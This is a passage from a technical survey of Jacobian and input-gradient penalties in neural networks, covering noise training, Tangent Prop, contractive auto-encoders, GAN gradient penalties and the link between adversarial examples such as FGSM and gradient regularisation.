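With few samples, less noise can make this function steeper. For example, if one training point is at −1 with target −1 and another is at 1 with target 1, the formula for Gaussian noise of standard deviation η reduces to m(x) = tanh(x/η²), whose slope halfway between the points is 1/η². At η = 1 the slope is 1, and at η = 0.3 it is about 11. As η shrinks, the function becomes almost flat at the two training points and rises steeply between them. A penalty on derivatives at the training points alone would permit the same steep rise.

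Training with noise improved results in Koistinen and Holmstrom's experiments. They fitted a sine curve from 40 noisy observations with a network of 13 hidden units. After ordinary training, the network's mean squared distance from the true curve was 0.0218. Training on ten times as many artificial points, with noise on both inputs and targets, reduced it to 0.0104, though they admit that the settings favoured the method. Kernel regression did better, at about 0.004. On a two-class problem with 44 examples, adding noise to the inputs only reduced the error rate from 28.1% to 18.9%. This was slightly better than kernel regression but well above the best achievable rate of 11.6%. They chose the noise level by procedures similar to cross-validation, which score each setting on examples left out of the fit, and warned against choosing it blindly.

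The penalty describes an average over all possible noise, so the number of noisy copies also matters. For a model that trains only the weights on top of fixed features, *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) shows that Gaussian input noise acts as a weighted form of weight decay in the limit of infinitely many noise samples. The noise can also soften double descent, in which test error peaks when a model has just enough capacity to fit its training data.

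### Smoothing splines and Sobolev penalties

Statisticians had penalised derivatives long before anyone trained networks this way. A cubic smoothing spline is the curve f that minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ ∫ f″(x)² dx.

A large λ pulls the curve towards a straight line, and a small one lets it pass through every point. Sobolev regularisation generalises this by penalising a norm that includes a function's derivatives up to a chosen order. Varga and colleagues regard double backpropagation as essentially the same idea, and smoothing splines as another special case.

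The spline's penalty is an integral over the whole range, including the gaps between data points, so it penalises a jump between two points heavily. Reed and Marks point out that the penalty from small noise acts only at the training points, whereas classical regularisation usually covers every x. The integral is easy to compute for a curve in one dimension but infeasible over all 256-pixel images, so penalties for networks sample it only at the training points.

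The older theory also shows that a derivative penalty suppresses high frequencies most. Differentiating a wave of frequency ω multiplies its height by ω, so a squared first-derivative penalty weights each wave in proportion to ω². Camuto and colleagues used this to study networks with noise in every layer except the output. The resulting penalty is a sum of Jacobian terms, one for each noisy layer, and it discourages high frequencies most strongly in the layers near the output. On photographs of house numbers, networks trained with the explicit penalty had test-loss curves similar to those of networks trained with noise, which suggests that the omitted higher-order terms mattered little there.

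### Tangent Prop: choosing the directions

Penalising ‖J‖_F² and adding isotropic noise both treat every direction in pixel space alike. But a digit recogniser should ignore a small rotation and respond to a stroke that turns a 3 into an 8. *Tangent Prop* (1991), by Simard, Victorri, LeCun and a colleague, proposed penalising the derivative only along directions known to leave the class unchanged. LeCun also worked on double backpropagation that year.

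Let sᵢ(α, x) be the image x after a transformation of size α, for instance a rotation by the angle α, with sᵢ(0, x) = x. As α varies, the image traces a curve through pixel space, and the curve's direction at x is the tangent vector

tᵢ = ∂sᵢ(α, x)/∂α at α = 0.

The objective for one example is

E + λ Σᵢ ‖J tᵢ − kᵢ‖₂²,

where kᵢ is the wanted rate of change of the outputs. For invariance kᵢ is zero, which leaves ‖J tᵢ‖₂². Summed over a complete set of perpendicular unit directions, these terms would add up to ‖J‖_F². For a 16-by-16 image that takes 256 directions, while Tangent Prop with horizontal and vertical shifts constrains two.

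To make a tangent vector for rotation, the program first smooths the image with a Gaussian blur, because black-and-white pixels change abruptly. It then turns the image by a very small angle, interpolates the grey levels at the new pixel positions, subtracts the unrotated image and divides by the angle. For shifts, convolving the original image with the derivative of the Gaussian gives the tangent vector directly (Simard, Le Cun and colleagues, *Transformation Invariance in Pattern Recognition*, 1998). A wider blur makes the linear approximation hold for larger transformations.

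The algorithm sends each tangent vector forward through the network, multiplying by the weights and activation slopes as in the third pass of double backpropagation, and then propagates the penalty's derivatives back. This requires one extra forward and backward pass per tangent vector. A network that is invariant to several small transformations is also invariant to their combinations, because the tangent vector of a combination is the corresponding sum of the individual tangent vectors. For example, a network whose derivative is zero for horizontal and vertical shifts is also locally invariant to diagonal ones. Six tangent vectors cover every small linear change of coordinates, including shifts.

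The evidence for Tangent Prop on digits was thin. Simard and colleagues used 480 black-and-white handwritten digits, trained on 10 to 320 of them with tangent vectors for the two shifts, and tested on 160 others. They plot test error against training-set size and report that Tangent Prop did better than ordinary backpropagation, but give no error rates in the text. In 1991 they were testing the method on handwritten postcodes. The 1998 chapter repeats the two original experiments and acknowledges that few others existed. It adds that a network without enough capacity will not benefit from so strong a constraint.

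The second experiment measured speed. A network with one input had to learn a function with three flat stretches. Training with distorted copies used several points on each stretch, while Tangent Prop used one point on each and required the derivative there to be zero. Tangent Prop converged after 1,300 sweeps through its data, compared with 8,000 for the distorted copies. Each sweep also took less time, which made Tangent Prop about ten times faster overall. Distorted copies resemble the originals so closely that each adds little information. Strengthening their effect means enlarging the distortions, which may eventually change the correct answer, whereas Tangent Prop's effect can be strengthened by raising λ.

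Todd Leen showed that, for an unbiased model, training on transformed examples corresponds to penalising changes in the output under the transformation, much as Bishop had connected noise with the Jacobian penalty. For infinitesimal transformations, the penalty weight is the variance of the distortions. In 2025, Jacobsen and colleagues extended the link to random noise. They start from the hypothesis that real data lie near a curved surface of much lower dimension than the input space, so Gaussian noise is almost entirely perpendicular to the surface. If the surface had six dimensions in a 256-pixel space, only about 2% of the noise's average squared length would lie along it. Projecting the noise onto the tangent directions penalises only the tangential part of the gradient, as in Tangent Prop.

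They tested this on surfaces in three-dimensional space, such as a rolled sheet and deformed spheres, whose tangent directions can be calculated from a formula. Noise that followed the surface improved generalisation on the strongly curved surfaces, and on the simpler ones it did at least as well as training without noise. Photographs have no such formula, so a program has to learn the surface from data or, as in Tangent Prop, rely on the few transformations that people can specify in advance.

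## Jacobian penalties for features, accuracy and generative training, from 2011

*Contractive Auto-Encoders* (Rifai, Vincent and colleagues, 2011) introduced an auto-encoder that penalises the squared Frobenius norm of the encoder's Jacobian. Unlike Tangent Prop, this method finds the important directions from unlabelled data. The penalty treats all directions alike, but the reconstruction term in the objective opposes it more strongly in some directions than in others, so the encoder stays more sensitive to changes in those directions.

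### Contractive auto-encoders

An auto-encoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. An encoder turns the input x into a list of features h, and a decoder reconstructs x from h. In 2011, researchers often trained auto-encoders on unlabelled data, discarded the decoders and used the encoders' weights to initialise a classifier.

The encoder here is a single sigmoid layer, h = σ(Wx + b), and the decoder reuses its weights in transposed form, Wᵀ. The objective for one example is the reconstruction error plus λ‖J_h‖_F², where J_h is the Jacobian of the features with respect to the input. Since a sigmoid unit with output hᵢ has slope hᵢ(1 − hᵢ), each entry of J_h is hᵢ(1 − hᵢ)Wᵢⱼ, and the penalty has a closed form:

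‖J_h‖_F² = Σᵢ (hᵢ(1 − hᵢ))² Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ².

The penalty takes about as long to compute as the reconstruction error. Training can lower the penalty by shrinking the weights or by saturating the units. Saturation lowers it because the factor (h(1 − h))² is 0.0625 for a unit at 0.5 but about 28 times smaller for a unit at 0.05. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, 86% of the contractive encoder's units were saturated (below 0.05 or above 0.95), compared with 13% for an encoder trained with weight decay.

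The penalty alone would make h constant, but a constant h holds no information about x, so the reconstruction would fail. Sharing weights between the encoder and decoder also prevents the network from reducing the penalty just by rescaling its weights. In a linear auto-encoder with separate decoder weights, dividing the encoder's weights by 100 and multiplying the decoder's by 100 would leave the reconstruction unchanged and make the penalty 10,000 times smaller.

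A linear example shows how the two terms select directions. Suppose the data have two coordinates that vary independently around zero, with variance 1 horizontally and 0.01 vertically. For an encoder that multiplies each coordinate by its own weight, let u be the square of that weight. With a squared reconstruction error, a coordinate of variance v contributes

v(1 − u)² + λu,

which is smallest at u = 1 − λ/(2v), or at u = 0 if that value is negative. With λ = 0.1, the best u is 0.95 horizontally and 0 vertically. The encoder keeps the direction in which the data vary and ignores the other.

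Rifai and colleagues expected the surviving directions in images to be variations such as shifts and rotations, which the decoder needs to tell neighbouring examples apart. As evidence, they computed the singular values of J_h, which measure how strongly it stretches the input along different directions. On greyscale photographs, the contractive encoder had fewer large singular values than the alternatives. *A Generative Process for Sampling Contractive Auto-Encoders* (Rifai, Bengio and colleagues, 2012) later used the directions with the largest singular values to generate new samples.

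The closest competitor was the denoising auto-encoder, which learns to reconstruct a clean input from a noisy one. Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, applied Bishop's expansion to it and found that small Gaussian noise penalises the Jacobian of the whole map from input to reconstruction. Training can reduce that penalty by changing the decoder, which the classifier does not use, whereas the contractive penalty acts on the encoder alone.

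In classifiers with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, the contractive encoder gave a test error of 1.14% on MNIST. Denoising with Gaussian noise gave 1.18%, weight decay 1.68% and a plain auto-encoder 1.78%. On a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the contractive encoder gave 47.9%, compared with 49.0% for the best denoising version and 55.5% for the plain auto-encoder. Encoders with smaller average Jacobian norms generally led to lower errors, with one exception on MNIST.

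Two stacked contractive layers had the lowest error on four of seven harder image tasks, although the competing models had three layers. They did poorly on digits over a background of random noise, with an error of 10.9% compared with 6.7% for a restricted Boltzmann machine, another unsupervised model. The linear example suggests that this is because a noisy background varies in every direction, so the reconstruction term preserves variation that a classifier should ignore.

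### The Jacobian and the classification margin

In *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues applied the Jacobian penalty to the whole classifier and gave a theoretical reason why it should raise accuracy. Their argument concerns the margin γ of a training example, the distance from the example to the nearest input where the network's decision changes.

Let s be the lead of the correct class, meaning its output minus the largest other output. On the way from x to the nearest decision boundary, this lead has to fall to zero. The spectral norm ‖J‖₂ is the largest factor by which J stretches any vector, so it limits how fast the outputs can change together. The difference between two outputs can change at most √2 times as fast as that. Therefore

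γ ≥ s / (√2 · max ‖J(x′)‖₂),

where the maximum covers all inputs x′ within distance γ of x. This is a local version of the earlier Lipschitz guarantee. (The published bound is twice as large because the proof takes a vector of length 2 to have length 1. A network with the outputs x and −x is a counterexample: at x = 1 the true margin is 1, but the published formula gives 2.)

A large margin limits the gap between training and test error. Suppose every training example has a margin greater than γ, and balls of radius γ/2 cover the possible inputs. If a new input shares a ball with a training example of the same class, the two are at most γ apart, so the network classifies the new input correctly. Errors can occur only in balls that contain no training example of the new input's class. If the data lie near a k-dimensional surface, the number of balls grows like γ⁻ᵏ, and the bound on the gap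 is proportional to γ^(−k/2)/√N for N training examples. With k = 6, doubling the margin divides the bound by 8. The network's depth and width do not appear in the bound.

The margin depends on the Jacobian everywhere in a ball around x, but Sokolić and colleagues penalise it only at x, which is weaker than the theory requires. They also replace the spectral norm with the Frobenius norm, which is never smaller, because the spectral norm's derivative requires a singular value decomposition for every example.

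### One formula for a family of penalties

Varga and colleagues compared penalties on the loss, the probabilities and the logits. Most of these penalties have the form ‖Jᵀw‖₂², where J is the Jacobian of the logits and w assigns a weight to each class. The table shows each penalty applied to the earlier two-class Jacobian with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4), whose squared Frobenius norm is 25. The first class is correct.

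| Penalty | Weights w | Value at p = (0.5, 0.5) | Value at p = (0.99, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double backpropagation | p − y | 6.25 | 0.0025 |
| Jacobian of the probabilities | each row of diag(p) − ppᵀ, summed | 3.125 | 0.0049 |
| Jacobian of the logits | each class in turn, summed | 25 | 25 |
| True class only | y | 9 | 9 |
| Random class | √m times a random class | 18 or 32 | 18 or 32 |
| Random projection | random vector r | 25 on average | 25 on average |

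The entry for double backpropagation rests on the earlier formula ∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − y). To prove it, substitute the softmax into the cross-entropy loss. Because the entries of y sum to 1,

L = −Σᵢ yᵢ log pᵢ = −Σᵢ yᵢzᵢ + log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ).

The derivative with respect to the logit zₖ is −yₖ + exp(zₖ)/Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) = pₖ − yₖ. The chain rule multiplies this by the gradient of zₖ with respect to x, which is row k of J, and sums over all classes, which gives Jᵀ(p − y).

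The random projection avoids computing the full Jacobian, which takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 passes for the standard ImageNet classes. Let the entries of r be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and let gₖ be row k of J. Then

‖Jᵀr‖₂² = Σₖ Σₗ rₖrₗ (gₖ · gₗ).

The product rₖrₗ averages 1 when k = l and 0 otherwise, so the average of the whole expression is Σₖ‖gₖ‖₂² = ‖J‖_F². The estimate is therefore unbiased. The proof uses only the averages of the products rₖrₗ, so it also holds for √m times a random unit vector and for √m times a randomly chosen class vector. Since Jᵀr is the gradient of the single number r · z, one backward pass is enough:

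```python
z = model(x)                                  # x.requires_grad_(True) beforehand
v = F.normalize(torch.randn_like(z), dim=1)   # one random unit vector per image
(g,) = torch.autograd.grad((z * v).sum(), x, create_graph=True)
penalty = z.shape[1] * g.square().sum() / len(x)
```

The factor `z.shape[1]` is the number of classes, m. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) includes it in the algorithm but leaves it out of one displayed formula.

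Hoffman and colleagues also worked out that, for a random unit vector, the variance of the estimate divided by the square of its mean is at most 2(m − 1)/(m + 2). With ten classes this bound is 1.5, so the standard deviation of a single estimate can be as much as about 1.2 times the true value. For a batch of 100 images with independent vectors, the limit falls to about 12% of the true value. The code printed by Varga and colleagues uses one random vector for the whole batch. The estimate is still unbiased, but errors shared by all the images don't cancel. In the experiments of Hoffman and colleagues on MNIST, training with one random vector per image gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as training with the exact penalty.

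Two of the penalties in the table almost vanish once the network is confident and correct. Similarly, Varga and colleagues preferred the logits to the probabilities because the softmax can make the gradients used in training very small. On 2,000 MNIST images, the random projection reached an accuracy of 97.79%, the full logit penalty 97.76% and the probability penalty 97.63%. Only the difference between the random projection and the probability penalty was statistically significant.

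### Accuracy without attacks

The next table gives clean accuracy by training-set size, but the baselines differ between papers. Sokolić and colleagues compared the penalty with weight decay on MNIST and added it to batch normalisation on CIFAR-10. Varga and colleagues added it to baselines they had already tuned, and Hoffman and colleagues added it to a network with no other regularisation.

| Source | Data | Training images | Baseline (%) | With penalty (%) |
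|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokolić and colleagues | MNIST | 1,000 | 94.00 | 96.03 |
| | | 5,000 | 97.59 | 98.20 |
| | | 20,000 | 98.60 | 99.00 |
| | | 50,000 | 99.10 | 99.35 |
| Varga and colleagues | MNIST | 2,000 | 97.39 | 97.89 |
| Hoffman and colleagues | MNIST | 300 | 90.4 | 91.3 |
| | | 60,000 | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| Sokolić and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 60.86 | 66.15 |
| | | 10,000 | 76.35 | 80.57 |
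| | | 50,000 | 87.44 | 88.95 |
| Varga and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 55.63 | 59.24 |
| | | 50,000 | 93.71 | 94.14 |
| Hoffman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 300 | 26.6 | 30.0 |
| | | 50,000 | 76.8 | 75.4 |

Sokolić and colleagues and Varga and colleagues both conclude that the penalty helps most when there are few training images. This is true in percentage points, but in the experiments of Sokolić and colleagues the share of errors that the penalty removed hardly depended on the amount of data. On MNIST it removed 34% of the errors with 1,000 images and 28% with 50,000. On CIFAR-10 it removed 14% with 2,500 images and 12% with 50,000.

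The other two groups' full-data results are less encouraging. The 94.14% on CIFAR-10 is the best of seven double backpropagation runs, one for each value of λ, six of which beat the baseline. The random projection, which had been the best method on 2,000 photographs, gave practically no gain on the full set at any λ. Hoffman and colleagues found that the penalty lowered accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 set by 1.4 points, though they had kept the λ chosen for MNIST.

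Double backpropagation is also harder to tune. Its best λ was 50 on 2,000 MNIST images and 1 on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, and in one set of runs accuracy collapsed once λ passed about 20. Varga and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the penalty vanishing when the errors are small, so that λ has to be large for the penalty to still have an effect. The random projection worked over a wide range of λ.

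Data augmentation, which adds shifted, cropped or recoloured copies of the training images, provides much of the same benefit as a Jacobian penalty. Sokolić and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on ImageNet at reduced resolution, using a layer-by-layer penalty that needs less computation. Without augmentation, the penalty raised test accuracy from 28.3% to 35.7%. The gap between training and test accuracy also shrank from 61.5 to 23.8 points, but mostly because training accuracy fell by 30 points. With augmentation, the penalty raised test accuracy only from 46.8% to 47.5%.

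### Sensitivity as a predictor of accuracy

If a small Jacobian improves generalisation, networks that generalise well should tend to have small Jacobians even without a penalty. Novak, Bahri and colleagues tested this in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), using thousands of fully connected networks and four image data sets. They mostly restricted the comparison to networks that classified every training image correctly, so that differences in fit to the training data could not explain differences in test accuracy. For each network, they computed the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the output probabilities and averaged it over the test images, which requires no labels.

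Networks with smaller norms generalised better. Training on random labels raised the norm and hurt generalisation, as did computing each update from the full training set, while data augmentation and ReLU activations lowered the norm and helped. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extended the comparison to convolutional networks and found that sensitivity predicts the test loss even before training, which would let practitioners choose between architectures without training each one.

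Part of this correlation may reflect the network's confidence. Novak and colleagues found that the Jacobian of the logits predicted test performance less well than the Jacobian of the probabilities. The Jacobian of the probabilities is the Jacobian of the logits multiplied by diag(p) − ppᵀ, which is close to zero when the network assigns nearly all the probability to one class. Such predictions are more often correct, so a small norm could accompany good accuracy even if the sensitivity of the logits were unrelated to accuracy.

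The CIFAR-10 experiments of Hoffman and colleagues are also evidence against a simple causal link between low sensitivity and accuracy. Dropout gave the best accuracy, 80.7%, although it raised the average norm of the logit Jacobian from 115 to 184, while the Jacobian penalty cut the norm to 4.0 and gave the worst accuracy, 75.4%. However, *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* reports that dropout lowers both the test loss and sensitivity to random perturbations, so the relationship depends partly on how sensitivity is measured. The evidence for a causal effect is stronger on small training sets, where the penalty did improve accuracy.

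### Flat at the training points, steep between them

The penalty acts only at the training points, so a network could in principle keep it low by learning a function that is flat around each point and steep between them. Kernel regression with low noise produced a curve like this from two points.

To answer this objection, Varga and colleagues trained a network with five layers of 64 ReLU units on 100 noisy samples of sin(5x) between −1 and 1, using the random-projection penalty. As λ grew, the learned curve became smoother everywhere, not only at the 100 points. The best λ, 0.03, reduced the squared error on noise-free test points to about a tenth of its value without the penalty. At λ = 1 the curve was too flat, and the error was 30 times the unpenalised value.

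To check whether the network could learn a staircase, they also added a copy of every sample at a distance of 0.001 with the same target. The network fitted these pairs, so they concluded that it could represent the staircase but that gradient descent does not find it. This check is fairly weak because sin(5x) changes by at most 0.005 over that distance, so a curve without steps that passes through one point of a pair usually comes close to the other.

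Training may avoid the staircase partly because of how biases affect a ReLU network. The network's slope changes only at kinks, where a unit switches on or off. A small change to a bias moves a kink but leaves the slope at the training points unchanged, so a penalty on the logit Jacobian gives the biases no gradient, as Varga and colleagues note. To build a staircase, training would have to place kinks just beside the training points, and the penalty does not directly push it to do so.

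The Jacobian at test images is better evidence, because the penalty was never applied to those images. Hoffman and colleagues found that its average norm fell there too, from 32.9 to 1.1 on MNIST and from 115 to 4.0 on CIFAR-10. The flat regions must therefore extend to new images of the same kind. Test images are still ordinary images, though, so this result does not cover inputs that an attacker would construct.

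Networks trained without a penalty do show some of the pattern the objection describes. Novak and colleagues measured a network's sensitivity along closed curves in input space that passed through three training digits, and found it much lower near the digits than between them. Sokolić and colleagues trained networks of increasing depth on 5,000 digits and found that the Jacobian's largest spectral norm fell with depth at training images but rose at test images. The deeper networks were still more accurate.

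Some steepness between examples is unavoidable. If two images from different classes are a distance D apart and the network is confident about both, the probability of the first class must fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0 between them, an average slope of about 1/D. A good penalty would spread this change out or keep it away from the data. The contractive auto-encoder did this. Rifai and colleagues measured how much the encoder shrinks the distance between a data point and random points around it, and found the strongest shrinking close to the data. The effect weakened up to about the largest distance between two training examples, beyond which saturation dominated.

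In *Higher Order Contractive Auto-Encoder*, Rifai, Mesnil and colleagues (2011) addressed the gap between training points more directly by adding a penalty on second derivatives, which measure how fast the Jacobian changes as the input moves. When these are small too, a function that is flat at a training point stays flat further from it.

### Gradient penalties in generative adversarial networks

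In 2017, researchers applied input-gradient penalties to generative adversarial networks (GANs), where a slope of zero would often be wrong. A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a critic, which scores images. The critic learns to score real images higher than generated ones, and the generator learns to raise the scores of its images by following the critic's input gradient.

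In a Wasserstein GAN, the critic D maximises its average score on real images minus its average score on generated ones, under the condition that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The maximum difference equals the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the generated images would have to move for their distribution to match the real one. Without the condition, multiplying D by a large number would increase the difference without limit. The first version enforced the condition by clipping every weight to a small range, but *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that this biases the critic towards overly simple functions.

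*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaced clipping with a gradient penalty, and the method became known as WGAN-GP. The critic minimises

average D(generated) − average D(real) + λ · average (‖∇D(x̂)‖₂ − 1)²,

where each x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real and a generated image. *Painting halos from cosmic density fields of dark matter* (2019), a cosmology paper that uses the method, notes that λ = 10 works well for a range of architectures and data sets. The critic has no batch normalisation, because the penalty concerns the gradient for each input separately.

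The target of 1 comes from the slope of the best critic. Suppose we pair generated images with real ones so that the average distance between them is as small as possible, and this pairs the generated image a with the real image b. The best critic's scores for a and b then differ by exactly ‖b − a‖₂. Since its slope cannot exceed 1, its score must rise at a rate of exactly 1 along the whole line from a to b.

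In a one-dimensional example, every generated image is at 0, every real one is at 3, and the critic is D(x) = sx. The critic is trained to maximise 3s − λ(s − 1)², so with λ = 10 its slope is 1 + 3/20 = 1.15. The real and generated scores then differ by 3.45, fairly close to the true distance of 3. A penalty of λs², which pulls the slope towards zero, would give s = 0.15 and a difference of only 0.45.

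In practice, WGAN-GP does not measure the Wasserstein distance exactly. It pairs real and generated images at random instead of using the matching with the smallest total distance, so on many of the lines between them the best critic need not have a slope of 1. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) proposes penalising only gradient norms above 1, which is all the Lipschitz condition requires, and reports more stable training that is less sensitive to λ. According to *Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective* (2019), the two-sided penalty also improves GANs that do not use the Wasserstein distance, which suggests that estimating this distance is not the main reason the penalty works.

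The same paper lists another successful variant, usually called R1, which Mescheder and colleagues proposed in 2018. It adds (λ/2)‖∇D(x)‖₂² at real images only, which pulls the critic's slope there towards zero. The slope should end at zero because, once the generated images match the real ones, the critic has nothing left to distinguish, and any remaining slope at the real images would push the generator away from the correct solution.

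The WGAN-GP and R1 penalties behave differently in a toy case with one real image at 0, one generated image at θ, and the critic D(x) = ψx. If the generator and critic both take very small gradient steps, θ changes at the rate ψ, and without a penalty ψ changes at the rate −θ. Then (ψ, θ) moves in a circle, and the generated image keeps passing back and forth over the real one. The WGAN-GP penalty pulls the size of ψ towards 1, so the critic still has a slope when θ reaches 0, and the generated image moves past the real one. R1 changes the rate for ψ to −θ − λψ. The extra term acts like friction on a pendulum, so both ψ and θ settle at 0.

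Training with R1 therefore has a stable end point but no longer measures distance. The StyleGAN image generator used R1 in 2019, and in 2025 developers of large video generators still used an approximation of it that avoids second derivatives.

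## Adversarial examples and the size of the gradient, 2014 to 2019

Researchers found in 2013 that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image could make a deep network misclassify it. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, whereas early explanations had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. If a linear model has the score w · x and an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, the attacker can move every pixel in the harmful direction, and the small effects add up. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the score can change by as much as εmn.

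This reasoning led them to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL).

With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, FGSM made a network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a simple attack as evidence for their linear explanation. The result also linked vulnerability to the input gradient, which double backpropagation had been designed to shrink.

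### The damage from a small attack

Suppose an attacker may add any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. To first order, the loss becomes L(x) + ∇ₓL · δ, so the attacker should make ∇ₓL · δ as large as possible. Writing δ = εu with ‖u‖ ≤ 1 turns this into ε times the maximum of ∇ₓL · u, which is the dual norm by definition. Therefore

max L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ ε‖∇ₓL‖\*.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, worked out which perturbation achieves this maximum. For an ℓp limit and an input gradient g, its entries are

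δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ) (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

With p = 2, this is a step of length ε along the gradient. As p approaches infinity, the exponent goes to zero and every pixel changes by ε, which is FGSM. As p approaches 1, the perturbation concentrates on the pixel with the largest derivative.

The logistic unit from the earlier example has weights (3, −4) and input (0.2, 0.1). Its loss is 0.598, and its input gradient, (−1.35, 1.80), has an ℓ1 norm of 3.15. An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.05 changes the input to (0.15, 0.15). The score falls from 0.2 to −0.15, so the unit now misclassifies the input. The formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.05 × 3.15 = 0.158, but it rises by 0.173, to 0.771. The second-order term, ½p(1 − p) × 0.35² ≈ 0.015 (where p is the probability of class 1), accounts for almost all of the difference.

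For a logistic unit, FGSM finds the worst ℓ∞ perturbation exactly, because the score is linear in the input. If s is the score in favour of the true class, the loss after the attack is

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − s)).

(The formula that Goodfellow and colleagues print also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by the label, +1 or −1, which gives the wrong sign for one of the two classes.)

The first-order formula can fail badly when the gradient changes over the length of the attack. The earlier unit with weights (120, −160) classifies the same input with near certainty, so its input gradient is tiny and the formula predicts a rise of 0.005, but the true rise is 6.0. The attack moves the input far across the decision boundary, and the size of the error p − y grows from almost zero to almost one.

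### Attacked training examples as a gradient penalty

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on the average of the loss at the clean input and the loss at the attacked one, recomputing the attack as the weights changed. The error rate of this kind of network under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Inserting the first-order formula into their objective gives

½L(x) + ½L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + (ε/2)‖∇ₓL‖\*.

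Training on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs is therefore equivalent, to first order, to penalising the input gradient with weight ε/2. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state this as a general result. FGSM training corresponds to penalising the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, and training with ℓ2 attacks corresponds to penalising its ℓ2 norm, the norm used in double backpropagation. For the logistic unit with ε = 0.05, the average of the clean and attacked losses is 0.685 and the penalised loss is 0.677.

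Drucker and Le Cun, however, penalised the squared norm. The gradient of ‖g‖₂² with respect to the weights is 2‖g‖₂ times that of ‖g‖₂, so the squared penalty mostly affects examples whose input gradients are already large. Training on attacked examples produces the squared penalty only if the length of each attack is proportional to ‖g‖₂. With δ = cg, the half-and-half objective becomes L + (c/2)‖g‖₂².

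Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, used the connection in the other direction, to train with gradient penalties. Their method, DataGrad, computes the ordinary weight gradient at x and at a slightly perturbed input, then divides the difference by the size of the step. This is a finite-difference version of the identity behind J-prop. They argued that several earlier forms of adversarial training, including those that use only attacked examples, were already minimising a gradient penalty. This holds for small perturbations, but an ε of 0.25 is not small when inputs range from 0 to 1.

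Ororbia and colleagues tested DataGrad on MNIST, using a network with three hidden layers. Under an FGSM attack of size 0.1 on the network itself, the ℓ1 version raised accuracy from 10.83% to 83.74%, and clean accuracy rose from 97.99% to 98.83%. Attacks based on the ℓ2 penalty never pushed accuracy below 92%, and they considered these much less of a concern, but the attacks were probably weak. The ℓ2 perturbation was a fixed multiple of the gradient, with no rescaling to a set length, so it was close to zero for digits that the network classified confidently.

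Lyu and colleagues preferred ℓ2 attacks for training because an ℓ1 penalty does not treat all directions in input space alike. On MNIST without convolutional layers, training with ℓ2 attacks gave a clean test error of 0.78%, compared with 0.84% for FGSM training and 0.94% without either. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the error of a small convolutional network from 12.93% to 12.28%. They tested robustness only with Gaussian noise. At a standard deviation of 0.3, ℓ2 training lowered the error of the non-convolutional MNIST network from 2.42% to 1.29%.

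They also argued that the danger from adversarial examples might be overstated, since random noise rarely produces one. But resistance to random noise is poor evidence of resistance to attack, because an attacker does not choose perturbations at random. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained a network with random noise of ±0.25 on every pixel, and FGSM still fooled it 86.2% of the time.

Neither group had compared gradient penalties with training on adversarial examples. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did so on CIFAR-10, training many copies of a network with six convolutional layers. They trained some with an ℓ1 or ℓ2 gradient penalty, some on a mix of clean inputs and single-step adversarial examples, and some on seven-step PGD examples. Plotted against regularisation strength, the curves for the penalties and for the matching attacks almost coincided. All the methods gave about the same trade-off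 between accuracy and vulnerability, and the average size of a network's gradient predicted its vulnerability whatever the training method.

The choice between the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the gradient also made little difference once the penalty weights were on a common scale. The two norms were almost exactly proportional across the trained networks, so lowering one lowered the other.

These attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, about 1.3 of the 255 steps between black and white. A first-order approximation is most accurate for attacks this small, so the agreement may not extend to larger ones.

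### Why the gradient grows with image size

By Goodfellow and colleagues' estimate, εmn, vulnerability should grow in proportion to the number of pixels if m stays fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that m shrinks as the number of inputs grows. To keep signals from exploding or fading between layers, standard methods start each unit with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to its number of inputs. A typical weight in a unit with d inputs therefore has size proportional to 1/√d. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient is the sum of d absolute values of this size, so it grows like d/√d = √d.

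Random noise does not have this effect, because most of the changes cancel. If every input of such a unit moves by +ε or −ε at random, the output shifts by about ε whatever the value of d. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can choose the changes so that they all add up. With Gaussian weights, the attack moves the output about 44 times as far as typical noise does for a 32-by-32 colour image, which has 3,072 inputs, and about 354 times as far for a 256-by-256 one.

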